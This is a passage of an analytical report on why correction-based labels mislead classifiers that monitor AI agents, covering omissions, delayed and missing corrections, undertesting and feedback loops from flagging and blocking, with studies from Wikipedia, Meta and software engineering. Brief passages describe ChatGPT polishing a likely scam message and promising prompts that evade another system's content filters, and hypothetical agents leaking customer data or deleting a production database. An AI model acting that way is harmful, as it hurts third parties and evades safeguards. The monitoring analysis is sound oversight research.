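People whose job is to check a document can be much better at correcting errors than Anthropic's testers. *For the record*, a review of AI tools that draft clinical notes from speech, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. If both figures are shares of notes, reviewers fixed nearly nine in ten of the notes that had such errors. Clinicians have good reasons to check, including responsibility for the patient and fresh memory of the conversation. The probability that an error is corrected therefore depends on who reviews the output.

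Even careful reviewers find some errors harder to catch than others. The same review warns that omissions may be especially hard, because the reader has to recognise that something is absent. A clinician can see a wrong dose in the draft and question it, but nothing in the draft shows that an allergy was left out. Editing also takes time, an average of 4.5 minutes per draft in simulated consultations, and a clinician with a full waiting room might not have that long.

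Omissions are a particular problem for correction labels because people are less likely to notice them, and when someone does repair one in code, SZZ often cannot trace the repair.

### Warnings that nobody acts on

Someone may also point out a problem without anybody fixing it. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) examined 5,652 comments on proposed code changes in 51 software projects. Four AI tools wrote most of the comments, and human reviewers wrote the rest. Language models judged whether each comment was "valid", meaning it made a specific suggestion a programmer could act on, and whether the final code followed it.

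| Who wrote the comment | Comments | Valid, acted on | Valid, not acted on | Not valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-CodeReview | 2,831 | 4.2% | 55.4% | 40.4% |
| code-review-gpt | 773 | 0.9% | 79.4% | 19.7% |
| ai-pr-reviewer | 713 | 19.2% | 57.9% | 22.9% |
| ai-codereviewer | 169 | 6.5% | 87.6% | 5.9% |
| Human reviewers | 1,166 | 60.0% | 20.5% | 19.6% |

Programmers acted on about three quarters of the valid comments from people, but on only 1% to 25% of those from the AI tools. The automatic sorting of comments seems reliable enough to support a gap this large. In a sample of 150 comments, it matched human labels 91.5% of the time on whether programmers had acted on a valid suggestion.

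The table doesn't show how many real faults programmers ignored, because a "valid" comment isn't necessarily correct. The tools may have made many specific suggestions that were wrong or too trivial to act on, and their models are now old. The study also compared the code only up to when the project accepted it, so a programmer who fixed the problem the following week would count as not having acted.

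It is risky to treat the lack of a fix as evidence that a warning was false, as Cursor did with Bugbot's unresolved reports. A fifth of the human comments were valid but programmers did not address them, even though colleagues who knew the project had written them. A team that labelled code "harmful" only after a fix would label all the code those comments were about "safe", including any with real faults.

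The way a tool presents a warning also seems to affect whether programmers act on it. Sun and colleagues found that programmers were more likely to act on comments that were short, contained code or came from a tool that a person had chosen to run. They also acted more often on comments attached to a particular block of code than on general comments about a whole file. Some of these comments may have been better. But if the same fault is more likely to get fixed when the warning is easy to read, the correction probability depends partly on factors unrelated to harm.

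### Serious bugs with missing records

Even when someone repairs a harmful output, the repair produces a label only if a record links the two. In *Fair and Balanced?*, Bird, Bachmann and colleagues (2009) found that commit messages linked 50% of fixed bugs to a commit in the Apache web server, 31% in Eclipse and only 8% in OpenOffice, an office suite.

They expected programmers to document serious bugs more carefully, but found the reverse. In Apache, 63% of fixed "minor" bugs had a link, compared with 15% of fixed "blocker" bugs, the most serious class. Apache had only 1,383 fixed bugs, so the exact figure for blockers is uncertain. Eclipse and the desktop environment Gnome, each with more than 100,000 fixed bugs, showed the same trend. A smaller project, AspectJ, showed no such difference, and neither did an older Eclipse dataset with less thorough linking.

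Bird and colleagues also found that the people who closed linked bugs tended to be more experienced. In Eclipse, the typical person who closed a linked bug had closed 457 bugs before, compared with 188 for all fixed bugs. Four of the five large projects clearly differed in the same direction. In OpenOffice, 88% of linked bugs were marked as having a verified fix, compared with 65% of all fixed bugs. The records therefore overrepresent bugs that went through a careful process.

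For AI oversight, the severity result is the most worrying. During an emergency, people may repair the damage without recording it. If an agent deletes a production database, engineers will probably restore it from a backup by whatever means they have, and the repair may never appear in the agent's session log. If the same agent names a variable badly, the user might correct it in the next message. Companies that investigate every major incident, as Meta does, partly avoid this problem.

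Researchers have disagreed about how much the missing links matter for predicting bugs. Bird and colleagues ran an existing prediction system, BugCache, on deliberately biased data and concluded that bias threatens such systems. A blog post, *The impact of bias in bug-fix datasets for defects prediction* (2012), reported preliminary results in which bias had a negligible effect under some conditions.

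Under the product formula, both could be right. The classifier's ranking depends on how the correction probability varies with the features available to it. If serious and minor bugs occur in similar-looking code, the missing links affect all of that code alike, and the ranking stays the same. But if most minor bugs are in the user interface, as in an example from Bird and colleagues, a model trained on linked bugs will give the interface too much weight.

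### People whose outcomes nobody checks

Medical researchers have studied what happens when the chance of finding a problem differs between groups of people. Many models that predict disease learn from test results and assume that untested patients are healthy. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, use the term "disparate censorship" for cases in which doctors test one group of patients more often than another. This can be reasonable if the less-tested group is healthier. The danger is "undertesting", when doctors test one group less than another at the same level of risk, so that more of the sick patients in the less-tested group are labeled healthy.

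Chang and colleagues worked out when undertesting makes a model rank one group's patients less accurately than another's. If the groups have the same features and the same risks, the model cannot distinguish them and ranks both equally accurately, though it may still underestimate everyone's risk.

They next considered groups whose typical features differ, although patients with the same features have the same risk. Under simplifying assumptions, they proved that undertesting the lower-risk group leaves no gap between the groups, but undertesting the higher-risk group can create one. A gap can also appear if the same symptoms indicate different risks in different groups. For example, heart attacks may present differently in women and men.

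Users of coding agents could fall into similar groups. Beginners are less able to recognise insecure code, and their vague instructions may lead an agent to make more unsafe guesses. They would then face more risk but make fewer corrections. If a classifier could recognise beginners' projects by their simple structure, it might wrongly learn that agents rarely do harm there.

*Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) compared how often doctors tested Black and White patients in the emergency departments of two American hospitals. At the Boston hospital, doctors ordered a complete blood count in 69.6% of White patients' visits and 60.5% of Black patients' visits. When the researchers matched visits by age, sex, main complaint and urgency, the gap narrowed to 63.0% against 61.3%.

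Some differences were in the opposite direction. In the matched visits, doctors ordered a troponin test, which detects heart damage, for 19.3% of Black patients and 17.2% of White patients. Using the same adjustment for race across all conditions could therefore make the labels for some of them worse.

These gaps are much smaller than the fourfold difference between Apache's minor and blocker bugs, and they would not reverse the order of two groups with clearly different risks. But the study measured how often doctors tested all similar patients, not how often they tested the ones who were actually ill. The gap among ill patients could be larger or smaller, and nobody can calculate it from records that lack diagnoses for untested patients.

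### Harm to people outside the conversation

A correction may be least likely when the person harmed is not the user, as in two of the ChatGPT conversations that Sheahan found. One user wanted to make a girl cry, and she could not object because she was not in the conversation.

In the other, ChatGPT first cautioned the user against asking for money, then polished a request for a gift card. A romance scammer would have been pleased with the result, and the possible victim would have received a persuasive message with no sign that an AI had helped write it. Even if the victim later recognised the scam and reported it to the police or a bank, the report would not be linked to the ChatGPT conversation.

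In a third conversation, ChatGPT repeatedly promised a user that its prompts would get past another system's content filters, and the user became frustrated when they did not work. Sheahan classes the fault as overconfidence and says the user's goal broke no rules. But a user with a worse aim would also complain only if the advice failed. A classifier trained on those complaints would learn to flag help with wrongdoing when it fails and treat it as safe when it works.

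Coding agents can also harm outsiders without the user wanting it. Suppose a developer asks for a tool to analyse sales, and the agent sends customers' names and addresses to an outside service. The developer sees a working chart and accepts the code. The customers cannot see the session. If one later complains to the company about unwanted mail, nobody is likely to trace the complaint to the agent.

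If nobody ever corrects a certain kind of harm, its correction probability is zero, and the product is zero however dangerous the outputs are. The weighting method described above also fails, because it would have to divide by zero and has no corrected examples to weight. Chang and colleagues had to exclude this case from their model of medical testing by giving every patient at least a small chance of a test, because otherwise the data might contain no signal to learn from.

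## Corrections that come late or follow a changed standard

A harmful output keeps the label "safe" until someone corrects it, which can take months or years. In a study of 19 software projects, classifiers trained on the labels available at the time found far fewer faults than the same classifiers trained with hindsight. People also correct outputs that were acceptable when they appeared, because a rule or fact has since changed. Both effects make recent AI-written code look better than older human-written code.

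### How many labels have arrived

Label delay is the time between an output and the correction that gives it its label. Consider only the harmful outputs that people will correct sooner or later, and suppose that each one has the same chance of being corrected in every month until it happens. The delays then follow an exponential distribution:

share labelled = 1 − exp(−w/m)

Here w is the time from when the output is produced to when the dataset is built, and m is the mean delay. If corrections take 12 months on average and the team waits three months, the share is 1 − exp(−0.25), or 22%, and the other 78% still count as safe.

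| Waiting time | Share labelled, with a mean delay of 12 months |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 22% |
| 6 months | 39% |
| 12 months | 63% |
| 24 months | 86% |
| 36 months | 95% |

In the report's running example, people eventually correct 50 of 200 harmful actions. After three months, they would have corrected about 11, so the other 189 would be labeled "safe".

A training set usually mixes outputs of different ages. If a team collects outputs at a steady rate for a year and builds its dataset on the last day, it will have 37% of the eventual labels overall, with about 62% for outputs from the oldest month but only 4% for those from the newest. A classifier that can recognise recent outputs, for example by the version of a tool they use, could learn to rate them as safer.

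Delay also varies with the kind of harm. Suppose people take one month on average to notice that an agent has broken a program, but two years to notice that it has exposed private data. Even if they eventually correct every case, after three months they will have corrected 95% of the broken programs and 12% of the exposures. The classifier will then underrate the exposures, just as it underrates harms that people never notice, but waiting longer would fix only the first error.

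### How long faults stay hidden

Real delays are less regular than the formula implies. *Problems with SZZ and features* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2022), a study of 38 Apache projects, found 20 bugs for which the programmer's message identified the earlier work that had caused them. Half of these bugs lasted five days or less, but four lasted more than six months, including one that lasted 474 days.

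The mean delay was 89 days and the median only 11. For that mean, the formula predicts that programmers would fix about 5% of the bugs within five days and leave 13% unfixed after six months. The actual figures were 50% and 20%. A team that sees many early corrections could therefore wrongly conclude that few are still to come. The sample probably also understates typical delays, because programmers can more easily identify the cause of a bug when they remember the change well.

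Security flaws can stay hidden even in heavily used code. Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library, reached users in March 2012 and became public in April 2014. Anyone training a classifier in 2013 on the known flaws would have labeled that code safe.

Correction delays are especially hard to estimate for a new AI product. If an agent has been in use for six months, no correction of its work can have taken longer than six months. The average delay observed so far will be short even if most corrections are still years away.

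### Training on the labels available at the time

In *The Impact of Dormant Defects on Defect Prediction*, Falessi, Ahluwalia and Di Penta (2021) measured how late labels affect classifiers, using more than 4,000 defects from 19 Apache projects. They worked with classes, which are units of code that usually fill one file each. They call a class "snoring" if it contains a defect but is labeled "clean" because nobody has fixed any of its defects yet.

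The researchers trained 15 kinds of classifier twice on the same old releases, once with the labels a team would have had at the time and once with labels based on the project's whole history. They then tested both versions of each classifier on later releases, using the whole-history labels.

In the median project, 54% of the defective classes already had the right label at training time. The share ranged from 18% to 98% across projects. Training on these incomplete labels reduced recall by about 90% in the median case, while precision did not change significantly.

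Recall fell much further than the number of labels did. Falessi and colleagues suggest that the extra "clean" examples led classifiers to predict "clean" more often. A classifier that flags only the cases it scores above 50% can lose nearly all its flags if its scores are halved. Lowering the threshold would restore some of them, but the classifiers also became worse at ranking defective classes above clean ones, and changing the threshold can't fix that.

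Even the labels based on the whole history may be incomplete. Falessi and colleagues left out the newest half of each project's releases to give defects time to be found. They say that this keeps the remaining error to about 1%, but they also cite their earlier finding that more than a quarter of defective classes can remain unidentified after this step. *On the Need of Removing Last Releases of Data* (2020), an earlier version of the study, adds that tests based on such incomplete labels are unlikely to identify the best classifier.

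### Vulnerability predictors without knowledge of the future

Researchers who train models to predict vulnerabilities have often labelled old code using every vulnerability known today, including those nobody had discovered when the model would have been in use. Jimenez and colleagues (2019) call this the "perfect labelling assumption". They retrained such models with only the labels available at the time.

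*An Empirical Study on the Performance of Vulnerability Prediction Models* (Sellitto, Sheykina and colleagues, 2023) reports that performance fell sharply. The retrained models had an average Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.08 on the Linux kernel, 0.22 on OpenSSL and 0.10 on Wireshark, a program that analyses network traffic. A coefficient of 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than chance.

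Sellitto and colleagues repeated the experiment on two web applications, the database tool phpMyAdmin and the teaching platform Moodle. They split the files into training and test sets without regard to date and gave them all the labels known today. The model scored 0.85 on phpMyAdmin and 0.79 on Moodle. They then trained it on three consecutive releases and tested it on the next one, still with today's labels, and it scored higher on the data as collected.

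Finally, Sellitto and colleagues kept the same order of releases but used only the vulnerabilities published before the test release came out. The scores were generally lower and varied much more from one release to the next. When they also removed clean files to balance the training data, some scores were worse than chance.

Keeping the releases in order was therefore not enough to make the test realistic, probably because many files barely change between releases. If a flaw was present in four releases in a row but discovered only later, today's labels mark the same file as vulnerable in both the training and the test data, so the model only has to recognise a file it has already seen.

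The drop may exaggerate how much worse the model became, because Sellitto and colleagues also limited the test labels to what people knew at the time. If the model correctly flagged a flaw that nobody had found yet, they counted it as a false alarm. Falessi and colleagues avoided this problem by using test labels made with hindsight, so their results are better evidence that late labels harm training itself.

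### Waiting longer means learning from older models

With a mean delay of 12 months, a team would have to wait about 28 months to get 90% of the eventual labels. In December 2026, it could therefore use only outputs from August 2024 or earlier. Khosravani and Mockus found no Claude Code commits from before March 2025, so the team's labels would describe the mistakes of older tools and include none of that agent's work.

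Falessi and colleagues measured a similar trade-off. They removed the classes labelled "clean" from the newest releases in the training data, because those labels were the most likely to be wrong. They kept the classes labelled "defective", because finding a defect later cannot make that label wrong. The table gives the average change in each score compared with removing nothing.

| Newest releases with "clean" classes removed | Precision | Recall | F1 (combines the two) |
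|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +17% | +41% | +33% |
| 2 | −1% | +67% | +37% |
| 3 | −27% | +45% | +7% |
| 4 | −39% | +29% | +9% |

Removing the "clean" examples from the latest one or two releases helped overall. Removing them from earlier releases too left the classifiers with less data, and most of the additional examples lost were probably labeled correctly.

The best waiting time could be very different for an AI agent than for human programmers. Programmers change their habits gradually, so a two-year-old release is still a reasonable guide to a project's next one. But a company can replace the model behind an agent overnight, and the new model may make different mistakes.

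If only the "safe" label has a waiting period, a new model's corrected outputs enter the training data at once, but its uncorrected ones enter months later. The first examples of its work are then all failures, and the classifier could learn to flag anything typical of the new model. With no waiting period, the opposite error occurs, because most of the new model's failures enter the data labelled "safe".

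### The six-month window

For many datasets of software bugs, researchers assume that a release contained any bug reported in the following six months, instead of tracing each bug to its origin. Herbold and colleagues searched the literature for evidence that six months is the right window and found none.

The six-month window causes two kinds of error. If a programmer introduces a bug after the release and fixes it within the window, the release is labeled as having a bug it never had. If a bug in the release stays hidden for longer than six months, the release is labeled clean.

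Herbold and colleagues compared the window with labels based on tracing each bug to the change that introduced it. For every file the window correctly marked as defective, it wrongly marked about one other file and missed two defective ones. One line in the paper's introduction gives the number of wrongly marked files as two, but the abstract, results and conclusion all support one.

The measurements also show where the errors come from. The table gives medians across releases, as a percentage of the files that were actually defective.

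| How the researchers identified bug fixes | Defective files found | Extra files wrongly marked |
|---|---|---|
| Original SZZ | 33.3% | 37.8% |
| Improved SZZ | 33.8% | 17.0% |
| Manual checks of the bug reports | 33.3% | 14.3% |

Identifying bug fixes more accurately removed more than half of the false positives but barely changed the number of misses. Even when people had confirmed that every fix repaired a real bug, the window still missed about two thirds of the defective files. A team could spend hundreds of hours checking corrections by hand and still miss most of the harm because it stopped looking for corrections too early.

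The tracing method can also be wrong, which weakens the comparison. Herbold and colleagues tested it on their 20 bugs with known causes. It gave the right releases for all 20, while the six-month window was right for 12 and the programmers' own notes about which versions a bug affected were right for 11. The person reporting a bug usually enters the version they are using and doesn't check older ones.

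AI developers could make the same mistake when they compare models. Suppose a company replaces its agent's model in February, and in March a user reports damage the old model caused in January. If the company counts complaints by the date they arrive, it will blame the new model. It needs to store the model's name with each action to assign late complaints to the right model.

### Outputs that became wrong later

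The faults discussed so far existed from the start, and people found them late. Other faults appear only when something outside the code changes. Herbold and colleagues report that Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues (2020) call a bug "intrinsic" if a specific change to the code introduced it and "extrinsic" if it came from outside the code, for example from a change in requirements. A new version of Java may break a program that ran well on the old one. Someone then has to edit the program, even though no earlier commit introduced the fault.

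SZZ will usually label an earlier commit "harmful" even when no commit was to blame. A better tracing method would not solve this, because there is no harmful commit to find.

Herbold and colleagues exclude extrinsic bugs from their data because they regard them as requests for improvement. They count an incompatibility with a new Java version as a misfiled bug report, but they don't give a separate figure for such cases. They accept that programmers have good reason to call these problems bugs, since something undesirable is happening and someone has to fix it.

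An AI system's output can become unacceptable in the same way:

| What changed | Example | What a classifier should learn now |
|---|---|---|
| A policy | An agent publishes code directly, as its company allows, and the company later starts to require approval | Flag publishing without approval |
| A law | An agent sets a shop's system to keep customer addresses for five years, and a new law limits this to two | Flag storage for longer than two years |
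| A fact | An agent installs a trusted software package, and attackers take the package over a month later | Flag this package, but not every installation |

The agent did nothing wrong in any of these cases, so it would be unfair to judge its work by a correction label. The label can still be useful for training a classifier. If someone goes back and corrects the old storage setting, the label "harmful" trains the classifier on the rule that applies today. The software package is a harder case, because nothing in the agent's action showed what would happen a month later. A classifier that learned to flag installations in general would mostly produce false alarms.

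Old outputs that nobody corrects cause more trouble. Suppose an agent publishes code without approval 1,000 times a month, and its company forbids this after nine months. The agent continues at the same rate for three more months, and people correct 60% of the violations. In the full year's data, 1,800 of the 12,000 unapproved publications are labeled "harmful". The classifier would give the action a 15% chance of being harmful, although the company now always forbids it.

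Waiting for late corrections would make this worse. If the team left out the newest three months because their labels were incomplete, it would remove every example of a violation, and the classifier would learn that publishing without approval is always safe.

A company can also relax a rule, which leaves "harmful" labels on actions it now allows. Delay can't cause this error, because it only affects "safe" labels. A team therefore can't assume that labels become more reliable with age and has to check them against the current rules.

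A classifier that follows written instructions, like the one in Claude Code's auto mode, is easier to update because its developers can edit the instructions. But if they test it on old corrections, they have to relabel the cases that the new rule affects. Otherwise the test will count decisions that follow the new rule as errors.

### Why young AI-written code looks better than it is

People often judge code by how many later fixes it needed. This favours recent code, which has had less time to reveal its faults.

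Suppose a study compares 1,000 commits that AI agents made six months ago, 150 of them faulty, with 1,000 that people made five years ago, 100 of them faulty. People eventually fix every fault, after a mean delay of 12 months. By now they would have fixed about 59 of the agents' faults and 99 of the people's. Counting fixes would therefore make the agents' commits appear 40% less likely to be faulty, when they are actually 50% more likely.

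Most AI-written code is recent enough for this to matter. Khosravani and Mockus report that agents' commits rose from 75,000 in December 2024 to 320,000 a month by mid-2025. Their comparison of bug fixes used data that ended in late 2025, so they could follow even the first Claude Code commits for only about eight months. That is another reason for caution about their finding that fixes followed Claude Code's work less often than chance would predict.

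Changes outside the code add to the bias. Over five years, new laws, customer requests and versions of Java may each force someone to edit code that was right when its author wrote it. If a study counts those edits as corrections, the human-written code will seem to have had more faults than it did.

A fairer comparison would follow every commit for the same length of time. Counting only the fixes made in the first six months after each commit would give 59 for the agents and 39 for the people, the correct ratio. But this works only if faults in both groups are found equally quickly. If a project has recently adopted better tools for finding bugs, its new commits will get their fixes sooner than its old ones did, which could make the agents look worse than they are.

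Young code looks better than old code when a study counts all fixes to date, but worse when it counts only this month's. In the example, less than 1% of the faults in people's five-year-old commits are still unfixed, compared with 61% of those in the agents' six-month-old commits. Nearly all of this month's fixes would therefore be to the agents' commits, even if agents and people had made equally many mistakes.

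## How a classifier in use changes its own future labels

Once a classifier is in use, its decisions affect which outputs people later correct. Flags draw attention, so people correct flagged outputs more often, regardless of quality. On Wikipedia, the mildest warning mark roughly triples the chance that someone reverts an edit near the mark's threshold. Retraining on such corrections partly trains the new classifier to copy the old one. When the classifier blocks an action, there is no outcome for anyone to correct, so retraining may teach the new classifier that the blocked action was safe.

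### Flags add corrections, and blocks remove them

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) uses the term "selective labels" for data in which earlier human decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. In its bail example, a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases that defendant. Detention also hides whether the defendant would have committed another crime, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out. Judges tend to release the people they consider safer, so a model that predicts well for released defendants may predict badly for detained ones.

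*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) expresses the problem in one line:

Y = Z × Y*

Y* is the true outcome, where 1 means harm, and Y is the recorded label. Z is 1 if the earlier decision let the outcome happen and 0 if it did not. If a classifier blocks a harmful action, Z and Y are both 0, so the record looks the same as that of a harmless action.

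When the classifier only flags an action, the action still goes ahead, but people are more likely to correct it. The flag may also lead people to "correct" harmless outputs more often.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 file deletions and 1,000 uploads, and 100 of each are harmful. People correct 30% of the harmful actions and 2% of the harmless ones when the actions aren't flagged. A flag raises these rates to 60% and 10%. The first classifier scores deletions higher than uploads for no good reason.

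| What the first classifier does with deletions | Harmful deletions corrected | Harmless deletions corrected | Deletions labelled "harmful" | Uploads labelled "harmful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 30 | 18 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Flags them | 60 | 90 | 15% | 4.8% |
| Blocks them | 0 | 0 | 0% | 4.8% |

If the first classifier flagged deletions, a second one trained on the new labels will score them as three times as risky as uploads. It will keep flagging deletions, and the next round of labels will seem to confirm its scores.

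If the first classifier blocked deletions, the second will score them as safe and let them through. The harm returns, people correct some of it, and a third classifier may start blocking them again. If the team instead left the blocked actions out of the training data, the second classifier would have no examples of deletions and would have to extrapolate from other actions.

The flags in this example also help people catch 60 of the harmful deletions instead of 30, so the labels miss fewer of them. But only 40% of the "harmful" labels on deletions are correct, down from 63%. If the classifier had also flagged uploads, both groups would have had a rate of 15%, and the comparison between them would have stayed fair.

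Statistical adjustment can't easily recover labels lost to blocking. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that the standard methods for biased samples often fail here, even when the data include everything the decision-maker knew. One obstacle is that these methods give extra weight to cases that resemble the blocked ones but have visible outcomes, and a classifier that blocks everything above a threshold leaves none unless the team lets a random share through.

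People who can overrule the classifier create another difficulty, because they may act on information that the log doesn't record. For example, a user might approve a blocked command because they know that the files it affects are copies. The log then contains an outcome for that command, but this outcome is weak evidence about similar commands that other users left blocked. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* shows that when decision-makers use information missing from the data, researchers may be able to estimate only a range for a model's performance.

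### What a flag does to a Wikipedia edit

Volunteers check Wikipedia edits for vandalism and honest mistakes, and revert the bad ones. Since the mid-2010s, ORES (Objective Revision Evaluation Service) has helped them by estimating the probability that an edit is damaging. A tool called RCFilters shows this estimate as a coloured mark in the list of recent edits. Yellow means "maybe damaging", orange "likely damaging" and red "very likely damaging".

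TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2021), in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, used data from 23 language editions to measure how these marks affect whether other people revert an edit within 48 hours. They compared edits whose scores fell just below a threshold with edits just above it, all within 0.03 on ORES's scale from 0 to 1. These edits should be almost equally good, but only those above the threshold are marked. Any sudden jump in reverts at the threshold, beyond their general rise with the score, is therefore probably due to the mark.

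At the "maybe damaging" threshold, the chance of a revert jumped from about 6% to 17%, so around two thirds of the reverts just above the threshold would not have happened without the mark. At "likely damaging", it rose from about 25% to 47%. At "very likely damaging", it rose only from about 73% to 80%, since people revert most of those edits anyway.

The effect depended on who had made the edit. Volunteers can see whether an editor has an account and whether they have a user page, Wikipedia's version of a profile. The table gives the estimated chance of a revert on English Wikipedia.

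| Mark | Editor | Just below the threshold | Just above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging | Has an account but no user page | 5.6% | 18.1% |
| Maybe damaging | Has an account and a user page | 4.0% | 7.4% |
| Maybe damaging | No account | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| Maybe damaging | Any editor with an account | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| Likely damaging | No account | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| Likely damaging | Any editor with an account | 15.5% | 44.5% |

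TeBlunthuis and colleagues conclude that flagging can make moderation fairer in some settings, but that the relationship is "complex and contingent". Among unflagged edits with similar scores, volunteers reverted edits by people without accounts far more often than edits by account holders. Flags narrowed that gap by exposing bad edits that volunteers would otherwise have let pass. However, the "maybe damaging" flag widened the gap between editors with and without user pages.

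If a team trained a model on reverts, these shifts would change what it learns about different groups of editors, because marking edits would strengthen one bias in the labels and weaken another. Near the lowest threshold, unmarked edits by editors without a user page are 1.4 times as likely to be labeled "damaging" as those by editors with one. Among marked edits, they are 2.4 times as likely. The ratio for people without accounts compared with account holders falls from 2.9 among unmarked edits to 1.3 among marked ones.

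Some of the extra reverts were surely justified. To check, the researchers looked for "controversial" reverts, which a third editor later undid. Among reverted edits by people without accounts, the controversial share fell slightly at the "likely damaging" threshold, from 3.1% to 2.8%. They found no clear change for editors without user pages. This suggests that the marks mostly led volunteers to edits that the community wanted removed. But a wrong revert counts as controversial only if somebody notices and undoes it, so this check, like correction labels, misses errors that nobody corrects.

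### Retraining Wikipedia's models

ORES largely avoided learning from the reverts it had prompted. Its edit-quality model learned from edits that volunteers had labelled for the purpose and from edits by established editors, which its developers assumed were fine. Halfaker and Geiger (2020) explain in *ORES* that the labelling tool hid who had made each edit to reduce bias against certain kinds of editor.

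The developers had recognised the risk of a loop early on. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Save ORES-guided edit-review decision data to improve accuracy of ORES models* (2016) proposed storing volunteers' decisions and using them to keep tuning the scores. One participant recalled Halfaker, who led the work on ORES, warning that such data were not directly suitable for training because ORES had influenced the decisions. Halfaker still thought it useful to store the false positives, which could show developers where the model went wrong.

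An early ORES model was biased even though editors' identities were hidden from the labellers. Soon after ORES launched, users complained that it was too harsh on anonymous editors, meaning people without accounts. Halfaker and Geiger describe how the developers tested this by scoring the same edits again as though an anonymous editor had made all of them. The early model rated nearly every edit as damaging, while a different type of model trained for the same task could still tell good edits from bad ones. The developers credit the complaints with revealing the problem.

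A newer model does learn from reverts. Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues trained it on edits from 47 language editions of Wikipedia (*Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia*, 2023). The edits came from the first half of 2022, when ORES was already helping volunteers on many of those editions. The researchers removed edits by bots and some edits from "edit wars", in which people repeatedly undo each other's work, but they don't mention filtering out reverts that ORES had prompted. ORES therefore probably influenced the new model, though they don't estimate how much.

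They also measured bias as the share of anonymous edits each model flagged, divided by the share of edits by registered users it flagged. The last column gives the chance that a model scores a random reverted edit above a random unreverted one.

| Source of the decisions | Anonymous share ÷ registered share | Correct ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Actual reverts | 7.93 | – |
| ORES | 20.02 | 0.84 |
| New model, with information about the editor | 9.54 | 0.88 |
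| New model, without it | 3.08 | 0.84 |

Trokhymovych and colleagues treat the ratio in the actual reverts, 7.93, as the target. By that standard, the new model is much less biased than ORES. But that ratio partly reflects volunteers' suspicion of anonymous editors. Near the "maybe damaging" threshold, volunteers reverted unmarked anonymous edits about three times as often as registered ones with similar scores. TeBlunthuis and colleagues also found that ORES was biased against anonymous editors, so anonymous edits were probably less damaging than their scores implied. A model that matched the actual reverts perfectly would reproduce this unequal treatment.

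The version without information about editors ranks edits about as well as ORES and has a much lower ratio. The developers still preferred the version with that information, which ranks edits better. But part of its better ranking on this test could come from predicting which editors volunteers distrust.

### An expert's check on Wikidata

A study of Wikidata shows that labels based on reverts can still be useful. Wikidata is a public database of facts that supplies search engines and voice assistants. In 2017, iPhones gave the pop song "Despacito" as Bulgaria's national anthem after someone vandalised the country's Wikidata entry.

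Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-Linguistic Fusion*, trained a vandalism detector on Wikidata reverts. They first filtered out edit wars and cases where people undid their own edits. This removed about 57.7% of the edits originally labelled "reverted", so the unfiltered labels would have been a poor guide to vandalism.

They then asked an experienced editor to judge 1,000 edits, chosen to cover the full range of scores from the new model and ORES. They left out the 245 that the editor was unsure about. On the other 755, the new model had a 93.2% chance of ranking a bad edit above a good one. On the full test set, with later reverts as the labels, the figure was 92.4%.

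This is good evidence that the model had learned more than the habits of the people who reverted edits. It is weaker evidence about difficult cases, because the sample excluded the edits that a person found hardest to judge. The sample's mix of scores also differed from that of ordinary edits, so the two percentages are not strictly comparable. A single expert may also share the community's habits, including its suspicion of newcomers.

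### What Meta's gates do to incident labels

Meta's Diff Risk Score is more exposed to lost labels, because Meta blocks the riskiest code changes at sensitive times. If the programmer submits the same change after the block ends, any incident still happens and the label is only late. If the programmer finds and fixes the fault first, the incident never happens, so the original version never gets a "harmful" label. When a manager grants an exception, the outcome can still be observed, but managers grant exceptions for particular reasons, so the approved changes are not a fair sample of the blocked ones.

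Suppose 200 of 100,000 changes would cause incidents. A gate blocks the 10% that a model scores as riskiest, which include 84 of the 200, and programmers repair all 84. The other 116 cause incidents, and none of them was in the blocked group. If Meta tested the same model on these records, the model would appear to catch no incidents, although it had helped prevent 42% of the original 200.

To avoid this problem, a developer can test a new model on changes that no gate affected. Abreu and colleagues tested their models on historical changes, but Meta had already restricted some changes during code freezes, first with experts' lists of risky files and later with a simpler model. If those restrictions led programmers to repair faulty changes, the incidents those changes would have caused are missing from the data. Abreu and colleagues do not mention this possibility when they discuss the study's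 limitations.

Preventing incidents can also affect a model's inputs. One feature of the simpler model was whether a file had been involved in an earlier incident. If the gate prevents an incident, it never enters the file's record, and later changes to the file look safer than they should.

Meta does not always block risky changes, so many of them keep their labels. But it now gives them extra review. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this extra review on 15,794 changes, all from the riskiest 5%. Half went through normal review. For the other half, Meta assigned an additional reviewer and warned the programmer before the change could go in. The programmer could bypass the warning by giving a reason.

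| Outcome | Change with extra review |
|---|---|
| Changes that programmers abandoned | +13.1% |
| Changes whose final version scored below the high-risk threshold | +9.6% |
| Long comments from reviewers | +9.0% |
| All comments from reviewers | +6.2% |
| Versions of each change | +4.9% |
| Time from first version to completion | +0.5% |

These are all relative increases. They show that extra review changed how people worked, but not that it prevented incidents. The researchers caution that a lower risk score is only a model's output, and that people may have reacted to the warning itself rather than to the additional reviewer's advice.

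Extra review could raise or lower the number of "harmful" labels, depending on what a team counts as a correction. If the team counted critical comments or new versions, extra review would create more of these labels. If it counted incidents, as Meta does, there would be one fewer for every dangerous change that review led a programmer to abandon or repair.

A second trial, covering 5,372 changes, gives another reason not to treat comments as a measure of harm. Meta compared its usual way of choosing the additional reviewer with one that favoured people who had recently worked on the same code. Reviewers chosen the new way commented 9.9% more, but Paraspatki and colleagues found no significant difference in how many changes ended below the risk threshold. Meta has since adopted the new method for all its high-risk changes.

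### When an AI makes the corrections

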